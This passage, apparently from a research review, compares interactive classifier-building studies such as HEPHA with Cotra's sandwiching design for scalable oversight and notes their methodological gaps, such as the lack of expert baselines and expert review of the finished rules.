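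The classifier studies partly follow Cotra's sandwiching design. HEPHA's participants had no professional knowledge of birds or eyes, and the researchers judged their rules against stored labels. The participants could also change the model, unlike those in Bowman and colleagues' study. But the tutorial and accuracy scores gave them expert help while they worked, which sandwiching does not allow. Their classifiers also started with only a handful of labels, so the participants did not begin with a model that was better at the task than they were.

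No ornithologist or eye doctor used HEPHA on the same images as the participants, so nobody knows how much accuracy the participants lost through lack of knowledge. Furby and colleagues tested both clinicians and lay people, but on different tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the original design to people who tell a language model what software they want, and proposes measuring success by the gap between non-expert and expert supervision.

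The classifier studies also didn't ask experts to read the finished rules, though an expert could have spotted a clause that scores well for the wrong reason. HEPHA's participants stopped when they ran out of time or passed an accuracy threshold, whereas in a sandwiching experiment they would have had to decide for themselves when the classifier was good enough to use.
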